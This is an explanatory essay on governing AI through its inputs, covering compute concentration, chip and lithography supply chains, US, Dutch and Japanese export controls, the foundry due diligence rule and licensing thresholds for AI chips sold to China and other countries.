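# Regulating AI through chips, cloud computing and software

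## How AI systems depend on chips, cloud services and software

Upstream control is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the inputs that developers need to build it: chipmaking machines, chips, rented computing power, software and the files that hold trained models. Since October 2022, for example, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Governments also use downstream rules, which apply to the people who develop, sell or use an AI system. Such a rule might require a hospital to test a diagnostic system before relying on it.

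Some researchers argue that a government needs some control over the inputs to AI before it can govern the systems that companies build from them. They usually focus on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this approach. Its argument depends on facts about the industry that supplies compute, so this section describes that industry first.

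### From a chatbot back to a lithography machine

OpenAI runs the assistant ChatGPT for around a billion people. A user's question goes to a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. OpenAI set these numbers during training, and they determine how the model turns a question into an answer. The weights are stored in a file, which software must load onto processors before the model can run. The dominant software for training and running models is PyTorch, a free library that began at Meta. PyTorch relies on lower-level code specific to each type of chip. For Nvidia's chips, this is CUDA, a platform that Nvidia built for its own hardware.

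AI developers mostly use processors in data centres that other companies own. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group figures showing that Amazon held 26% of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI) and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time, with 3% and 2%.

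Those shares cover ordinary business computing as well as AI, so they are only a rough guide. Ownership of AI chips is a better guide, and it is more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Few other companies could afford to join them, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026.

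An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that models require. Nvidia designs most of them. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped about 65.5% of new AI computing capacity, according to Voronoi, a data-graphics site. Voronoi's figures imply shares of roughly 22% for Google, 5% each for AMD and Amazon, and 3% for China's Huawei. These shares are measured in "H100-equivalents", which convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s by comparing peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic. Sastry and colleagues gave Nvidia over 90% of the market, but they were measuring its share of data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which include Nvidia's chips. Their figure left out Google's in-house chips, which are not GPUs and supply about three quarters of Google's own compute.

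Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design these chips and have them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The foundry is usually TSMC of Taiwan, which had 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market analysts Counterpoint Research. Samsung had 6% and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, had 5%.

TSMC's market share depends on what one counts. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, includes firms that manufacture their own designs and expects TSMC to have 44% of the industry in 2026. Narrower counts matter more for AI, and they give TSMC a larger share. Sastry and colleagues put it at about 90% of contract manufacturing for the more advanced generations of chip in 2020. Intel and Samsung do compete with TSMC on the most advanced chips, and both released chips of the newest "2-nanometre" generation before it in early 2026, according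 to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those were processors for laptops and phones, and making them well doesn't guarantee orders for AI chips.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit in the same package as the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (figures are rounded). The Chinese memory maker CXMT, which had reached 10% of the market for memory chips of all kinds, does not appear among the suppliers of high-bandwidth memory.

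Only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses to print the finest circuits on silicon wafers. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and ASML cannot expand production quickly. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, and customers keep raising their forecasts. Shilov (2026) found in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that demand would probably exceed supply in both years. Economists call such supply inelastic because more spending does not soon produce more machines. Some analysts think a chipmaker could produce high-end chips with other equipment, though much less efficiently.

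### Training a model and running it

Developers use chips for two quite different jobs, and a control that works on one may do little about the other.

Training sets a model's weights. The developer starts with arbitrary numbers, has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over a large part of the written internet. A single chip would take too long, so the developer splits the work over thousands. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the model, then has to exchange results with the others before the next step can begin. These exchanges continue for weeks or months. If the links between chips are slow, expensive processors sit idle, so developers have put their training chips in one place and joined them with very fast networks.

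In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described the resulting machines as tens of thousands of chips drawing up to dozens of megawatts. Their example is a cluster of 20,000 H100s. A standard server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 servers need more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's total capacity across all its sites and uses had reached 1.9 gigawatts.

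Running a trained model, called inference, does not change its weights. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a frontier model needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips". Users' questions are independent of one another, so a company can place copies in many data centres with no fast link between them.

Training does not appear to take most of the world's compute, because a service with a billion users has to run a great many copies of its model. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Amazon and Nvidia, now several years old, that inference (running trained models) made up 80% to 90% of the AI work on their hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research and training combined, and that in 2024 most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. For regulation, the relevant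 comparison is between one training run and one running copy. A government can stop someone from training a frontier model by denying them access to large clusters. But someone who obtains the finished weights needs only a few dozen chips to run the model, and Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls work less well against small deployments.

### Four properties of compute

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute and people with the skill to combine them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute matters a great deal. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of about 350 million in thirteen years, and performance on the training task improved predictably with it. They also argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs, for four reasons.

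Compute is detectable because a large data centre needs land, cooling, building permits and about as much power as a town. The world's AI chips together require over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. They also raise a more serious difficulty, which is that finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing. Specialist frontier developers hold only a minority of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025.

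A cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, whereas a training cluster mostly reads from local storage. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues suggest in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that a cloud provider could tell the two apart from this difference, without looking at a customer's data.

Compute is excludable, because people can use a chip only if they have one or rent it from someone who does, and the person who has the chip can always cut off a renter's access. It is also rivalrous, because two people cannot use the same processing time. A published algorithm is neither excludable nor rivalrous. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method, and the mathematics of AI is no easier to withdraw once published.

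Compute is *quantifiable*. Chips can be counted, and each has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth, from which export law derives its own measure of performance. The owner of the chips can quantify compute more accurately than an outsider can. Epoch AI, which specializes in such estimates, puts the capacity that Google DeepMind was using in December 2025 at 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and its *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its intervals span a factor of about two. A regulator that wants exact numbers will have to require companies to report them.

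The last property is the *concentrated supply chain*. One company makes the critical machines and one foundry is dominant, so a government needs the cooperation of very few companies, provided they are in its own territory or a friendly state's.

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the finished model, on each property. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
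|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Few companies can produce a frontier model, and a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can decide who uses them. It loses that control if the weights are stolen or it publishes them, because copies cost almost nothing, work as well as the original, and remain usable when others are deleted. Published data and algorithms are hard to control for the same reasons.

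### What governments could do with it

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building what. Cloud providers could report very large training jobs to a regulator, and an international registry could record who holds which AI chips. Allocation means influencing who can build AI systems. A government can give academics free computing time, deny chips to a rival country or, more speculatively, buy a large reserve of compute and release it slowly to control the pace of progress. Enforcement means making developers follow the rules. A provider could cut off a developer that broke safety law, or manufacturers could limit how many chips a buyer can link together, keeping clusters too small for a frontier training run. Under one proposal, several parties would share control of a cryptographic "start switch"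 for the riskiest runs.

Much of this was untested when the nineteen authors wrote the paper, and they disagreed about which of the ideas were desirable. Several worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate its business. In their summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about that interest "healthy".

### Two forms of the precondition claim

The idea that control of inputs must come first can mean two things. In the strong version, rules on AI developers and users will fail unless the government also controls some of the inputs, whatever the aim, from preventing catastrophe to stopping a biased hiring tool. In the weak version, only some aims of AI governance need control of inputs, and others may be achieved without it.

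*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) is much more cautious than its title. It calls compute governance "one option among many for policymakers" and says that penalties after the fact are probably appropriate for many harms, especially those from inappropriate use. It supports controls in advance where the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate for. It also warns that compute controls would miss dangerous specialised models that take relatively little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A rule strict enough to catch specialised models of that size would also catch a great many harmless ones.

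Sastry and colleagues say that their four properties do not establish that compute governance is necessary. They argue, however, that rules on the deployment of AI cannot by themselves protect against the most severe risks. Because a single copy runs on so few chips, regulators will not find every copy, least of all those that criminals or hostile states have stolen. Some harms also do not depend on how widely a model is deployed. One user could obtain the design of a new pathogen and pass it on, and a model could do damage inside the company that built it before any release. Rules must therefore also cover the development of such models, and a regulator has to know who is developing them to enforce those rules. Of the inputs it could track for that purpose, they consider compute "likely the most feasible".

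In the last step of the argument, compute becomes a way to find developers who do not come forward. The rule on development still applies to the developer, which makes it a downstream rule. How much a government needs to use compute this way depends on how many such developers there are and whether it could find them in other ways, such as through whistleblowers or the public announcements of companies that want customers.

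The two forms also require different evidence. One example of a government achieving an important aim through rules on developers and users alone would refute the strong form. The weak form is much harder to refute, and it is not very informative unless someone specifies which aims need which control and shows that the control works.

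## Controls on chipmaking machines and factories

Chip manufacturing is a good test of upstream control because there are already results to judge. The United States and its allies have restricted China's access to chipmaking machines since 2022, and China has spent heavily on learning to do without them.

### What a maker of AI chips needs

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a photomask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Engineers estimate the narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure as

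$$\text{line width} = k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ depends on the factory's process and is about 0.3 in a good one. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, which gives lines of about 43 nanometres. ASML's standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12.

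A factory without EUV can still print finer lines by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns. TSMC made its first "7-nanometre" chips this way. (The names of chip generations no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip.) But every extra exposure takes machine time, and a slight misalignment between exposures can ruin the chip.

Defects matter more for AI chips than for most others because AI chips are so large. In the simplest model, the share of chips that work, called the yield, is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, about 74% of phone processors covering one square centimetre would work, but only about 9% of chips the size of Nvidia's H100, which covers about eight square centimetres. Real yields are higher because designers add spare circuits and companies sell chips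 with the faulty parts switched off. Even so, a company that makes good phone processors may be far from making AI chips in quantity.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, because a model produces an answer piece by piece, and the processor must read a large part of the model's weights for each piece. Manufacturers make this memory by stacking chips and running thousands of vertical connections through them, so a company that makes ordinary memory well can still struggle with this kind.

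Advanced packaging then joins the memory and the processor on a shared base with very dense wiring. Samsung makes both components, but Wang (2026), in *Samsung's packaging gap clouds chip comeback as TSMC, Intel push ahead*, describes packaging as a weak point in the company's bid for more of the AI chip business.

Before a chip can be made, engineers lay out its billions of transistors with design software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. A Chinese designer with an installed copy can keep working for a while, but it needs valid software keys and, for each new manufacturing process, updated tools. The US government cut off sales of this software to China in May 2025 and restored them about six weeks later during trade talks, too soon to tell how long Chinese designers could have kept working under the cutoff.

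Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, now argues that it can make chips faster without shrinking transistors. Under its "Tau Law", it would shorten signal delays inside the chip by improving devices, circuits, systems and algorithms together. That approach depends heavily on design software, which DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Tau Law exposes China's EDA gap* (2026) identifies as a Chinese weakness, though the Chinese supplier Empyrean is making progress on tools for memory chips.

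A producer needs all four of these inputs, so the scarcest one limits its output. A country that has the lithography it needs but no high-bandwidth memory will have many processors it can't use well.

### The American, Dutch and Japanese controls

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, began requiring licences for advanced chips and certain chipmaking equipment going to China. It also restricted the help Americans could give advanced Chinese factories, which matters because chipmaking machines need constant servicing. The bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the equipment controls a year later.

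The foreign direct product rule extends American law to foreign companies. The bureau can require a licence for an item made in a foreign factory with certain US technology or software, or with equipment derived from them, even if the item never enters the United States. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment. In December 2024, the bureau created new foreign direct product rules, put controls on high-bandwidth memory, and added 140 organisations to its Entity List, which names parties that may not receive specified goods without a licence (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*).

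Small technical errors can undo such controls. The bureau meant to cover factories making memory of the "18-nanometre half-pitch" generation, but it took the dimensions from an industry roadmap. Manufacturers' actual memory cells were larger, so some factories were not covered. In January 2025 the bureau raised the limit on cell area from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres to cover them. It also restricted parts and software that improve the resolution or alignment of DUV machines, since a factory could otherwise buy a permitted machine and upgrade it.

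The Netherlands and Japan have their own controls. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has not allowed it. Since 2023 the Dutch have also required export licences for the more advanced DUV machines, and Japan has required them for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. China can still buy a lot of older equipment. Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

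The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, aims to close that gap by pressing allied governments to tighten their restrictions on equipment for China. ASML might then have to stop serving its Chinese customers, and Japanese suppliers such as Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could also lose sales. The Dutch government insists on deciding for itself what Dutch companies may export, and its trade minister planned to lobby against the bill in Washington. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to agree on such restrictions rather than have one country impose them on the others.

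On 8 December 2026 IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to 2027. A day later the bill was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was expected to pass the package within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). On 9 December the text still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

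### The foundry due diligence rule

Controls on equipment do not stop a Chinese company from ordering chips from a factory in Taiwan. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip, the Ascend 910B, and found a processor made by Taiwan's TSMC, although US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design firm whose order matched the processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

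The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why a foundry may not know what it is making. A customer's contract can forbid the foundry to study the design files, and the chip's performance may be hard to work out even from those files. The customer can also order a modest chip and have a different company package it into a more powerful product. Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but the bureau concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits.

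So in January 2025 the bureau reversed the burden of proof. A foundry now has to work through these steps:

1. It checks the manufacturing process. The rule covers logic chips made at the "16/14-nanometre" generation or finer, or with transistors that are not flat. A foundry knows this without asking anyone.
2. If the chip is covered, the law presumes that it is a restricted chip for data centres. The foundry must obey all the export rules for such chips unless it can rebut the presumption.
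3. It can do so by showing that the designer is trustworthy. "Approved" designers have passed US government vetting, and the first list had 33 of them, including Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet. "Authorised" designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and let the foundry report on them to the bureau.
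4. If the designer is neither, the foundry can rely on the number of transistors in the finished package. It must do the packaging itself outside the embargoed countries, or the customer must use one of 24 approved packaging companies. Whoever packages the chip must then attest that the total is below 30 billion. Where there is no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

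The transistor count is estimated by multiplying the chip's area by the density that the manufacturing process allows. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip reaches 30 billion transistors at 300 square millimetres. An H100 has 80 billion and is well over twice that size. The test is crude, but a customer's assurances cannot change the result.

Authorised status was meant to be temporary. From April 2026, a designer would have kept it for 180 days after applying for approval. A later rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the cut-off to 31 December 2026.

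A Chinese company could get around the transistor test by setting up a design firm in Southeast Asia, dividing its design into chips that each fell below 30 billion transistors, and having them made in Korea or Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mostly a rule about data centres, but it also makes this harder. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

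*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the clearest account of the change. A foundry can no longer use the transistor count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country of concern, such as China or Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The designer must instead have approved or authorised status. Chinese-owned firms cannot get that status, so they can no longer rebut the presumption. A legitimate start-up in Singapore can apply, but it must wait for a US government committee to approve it before it can have a small chip made as freely as before. Korean companies worry about losing such customers, and six of the 24 approved packagers, including Samsung, are Korean.

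Much still depends on knowing who owns the designer. If a Chinese buyer hides its ownership behind a firm in a country outside the list, that firm can still use the transistor route.

### Counting chips at the factory gate

The foundry rule is designed to stop particular orders. Some researchers want governments to go further and record every new AI chip as it is made. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) includes this in a plan that would let governments halt dangerous AI development if they chose to. Governments would track production closely enough to ensure only monitored data centres received new chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but a government with milder aims could use the same records.

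Counting chips during manufacturing is practical because so few companies make the chips and their memory. Inspectors could compare the foundry's count of working processors with the packager's count of finished chips and the memory makers' deliveries. An H100 uses five working stacks of memory, for example, so a million stacks are enough for at most 200,000 H100s. To hide a large batch, a company would need false records at several firms, probably in more than one country.

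Chips that have already left the factory are much harder to find. There are millions of them, and Barnett points out that smuggled ones may leave no trace in financial or supply-chain records. Others may be in military data centres, where no state will admit a rival's inspectors. Counting new chips from today doesn't locate any of these, but it does stop the unknown stock from growing.

Foundries must already send the bureau quarterly reports on authorised designers, with product names and quantities. They do not have to report on approved designers, which include Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon, the companies that design most of the world's AI chips. The reports can therefore help the bureau spot a suspicious new designer, but they are almost useless for calculating how many AI chips are made worldwide.

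A census would also depend on production staying in a few cooperative places. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the time to make use of this concentration is running out. Devices that measure a chip's use from inside it might take up to four years to develop and four more to spread, and Ansari thinks manufacturing may not stay concentrated for much longer than that. Counting at the factory gate needs no new hardware, so it could begin sooner, but it cannot cover Chinese factories unless China agrees.

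### What China makes without the machines

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and relies on repeated deep ultraviolet (DUV) exposures. In 2023 it made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone. TechInsights examined a newer Huawei processor made by SMIC in late 2025 and found that SMIC had improved on that process but remained well short of the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre chips, which had been on sale since 2020. This put China more than five years behind in chip density.

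Huawei and SMIC do not publish yields, so outsiders depend on leaks. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors worked, about double the share a year earlier. That is still poor by TSMC's standards. Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the number several times higher, partly because Huawei still had a stock of processors from TSMC.

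Voronoi puts Huawei's share of new AI computing capacity in late 2025 at about 3%, which also suggests that Huawei is a small producer. SMIC's larger share of the foundry market is a poor guide to its AI chip output, because it covers all kinds of chips and SMIC makes many older ones.

Memory may now hold China back more than lithography does. CXMT sells plenty of ordinary memory but is not yet a main supplier of high-bandwidth memory. When TechInsights opened Huawei's Ascend 910C in 2025, it found older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei announced the same year that its 2026 chips would use memory of its own design.

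China's work on chipmaking machines has gone further than many Western officials expected. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Private money is also going into less prominent parts of the supply chain. A photomask company chaired by a former head of SMIC has begun preparing to list its shares, according to DIGITIMES's *Former SMIC CEO targets China photomask IPO after 12-inch wafer bet* (2026).

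### Do the controls buy time or speed China up?

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the 2022 controls "significantly reduced" China's ability to make advanced AI chips by itself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued instead that American restrictions spur Chinese companies to build their own industry. Both have a stake in the question, since the bureau wrote the controls and Nvidia loses sales because of them.

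The best evidence for delay is that SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018 and never received it. With a few dozen of those machines and the engineers to service them, SMIC would very probably be making better chips today than it can with repeated DUV exposures. The TSMC processors in Huawei's products are also evidence of delay, because Huawei would not have needed them if it had an adequate domestic supplier.

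The argument that the controls sped up China's toolmaking is that they gave local toolmakers customers. A Chinese factory that could buy the best foreign machine had little reason to test an inferior local one. Once it could no longer count on foreign supply, it started giving local toolmakers orders and, perhaps more importantly, the chance to find faults in their machines. This account of the incentives seems right to me, but the effect is easy to overstate. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls, and would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway.

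Both effects can be real, and a rough calculation with invented numbers shows how they trade off. Suppose that controls cut China's output of AI chips to a fifth of what it would have been, but raise its annual growth from 40% to 60%. Output would take about twelve years to catch up with the level it would have reached without controls. If growth rose to 100% instead, it would take about four and a half years. The outcome therefore depends on how much extra growth the controls cause, which nobody has measured. China's rapid progress since 2022 doesn't show how much, because some of it would have happened regardless.

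The calculation also treats all controls alike, though their effects differ. A ban on finished AI chips gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but a ban on machines and high-bandwidth memory limits how many of those customers Huawei can supply. The acceleration argument is therefore stronger against a ban on chips, and a government could refuse to sell China the machines while allowing some chip sales without contradicting itself.

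## Licences for selling AI chips abroad

The United States requires exporters to apply for a licence to sell AI chips to China, but has never imposed an outright ban. Officials decide how readily to grant licences. Since 2022 the government has repeatedly changed which chips and buyers need one. In January 2026 it also made licences to sell some chips to Chinese buyers easier to get, but kept those chips on the controlled list.

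### How a chip comes to need a licence

An exporter first classifies the product. Entry 3A090 on the Commerce Department's control list covers AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them, so a server containing H100s needs the same permission as the chips alone. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships directly to another country.

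The exporter then looks at the buyer. The US government keeps a list of arms-embargoed countries, called Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Sending a controlled chip to any of them requires a licence. So does selling one to a company elsewhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country or in Macau, such as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm.

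Officials review each application under a policy that the rules set in advance. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, and many companies don't bother to apply. Under "case-by-case" review they weigh each sale on its merits. When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved some chips to case-by-case review in 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

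### How the rules measure a chip

The present definition of a controlled chip dates from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote entry 3A090. It rests mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, the chip can theoretically perform. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these steps make up most of the work in a neural network. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers' advertised speeds already count both, so in practice one multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts.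 The calculation excludes advertised speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres (counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors). The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.5. A data-centre chip falls under entry 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

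| Paragraph of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| .a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| .a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| .b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| .b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Paragraph .a covers the most powerful chips, and paragraph .b covers the next level down. Neither paragraph covers chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres if their TPP is below 4,800.

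Without the density test, Nvidia could have avoided the rule by cutting an H100 into four small chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960, and leaving the buyer to connect them. Each small chip would still have a density of 19.5, so the rule covers it. Cutting the H100 into ten would bring each piece's TPP just below 1,600, too low for the rule to cover, but the buyer would lose much of the speed to passing data between the pieces.

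Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below these limits. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, 32 below the limit in the third row. Its silicon is the same size as the H100's, so its density is about 2.9, which is too low for the fourth row.

The formula ignores memory speed, which matters a great deal for inference. An H20 can read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3.35. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says the H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, a later version of the H100, but is arguably better than the H100 at running models. The 2023 rule therefore limited the chips China could buy for training far more than those it could buy for inference.

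### Selling weaker chips to China

The first chip controls had a military purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited China's strategy of using civilian technology to modernise its armed forces. The controls applied to chips that combined high arithmetic performance with links to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but roughly the same arithmetic performance as the A100 and H100. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the bureau restricted them in October 2023. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

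The October 2023 rule dropped the test of link speed and added the density test. Nvidia then sold the H20, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, although it passed every numerical test in the rule. US export law lets the bureau impose such a requirement on a company without first changing the published thresholds.

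The administration reversed course in July 2025 and said it would allow H20 sales. By then Nvidia had gone a whole quarter without selling any H20s in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying them.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms a month later. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, is within these limits, and AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, is only just within them. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, is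 far above the TPP limit at about 36,000.

To qualify, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States. A sample from each shipment must be tested on US soil by an independent American laboratory, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

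The looser policy covers only exports from the United States to China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, US officials still apply a presumption of denial. So a Chinese firm has a better chance of getting the chips at home, under its own government's control, than in a third country where US officials might find them easier to inspect.

The government granted licences in May 2026, but few sales followed. Nvidia told investors that China's H200 purchases made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Larger sales could still matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029. However, the cap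 would allow Nvidia to export that many only after it had shipped six million to customers in the United States.

### Licensing the rest of the world

A Chinese company can also get access to American chips through a third country, either by having them sent on illegally, which export officials call diversion, or by using them in that country. The Biden administration tried to address both with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions.

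The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import chips with few restrictions, and countries under arms embargoes could expect to be refused licences. The rule rationed chips by TPP for the large group in between. A buyer there could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, enough for about 1,700 H100s. Larger orders counted towards a national limit of about 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

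Companies that wanted to build big data centres in the middle tier could apply to become "validated end users". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that American and some allied companies could build almost anywhere outside arms-embargoed countries under a single authorisation. In return, they had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Companies from elsewhere could apply for a narrower status with its own limits.

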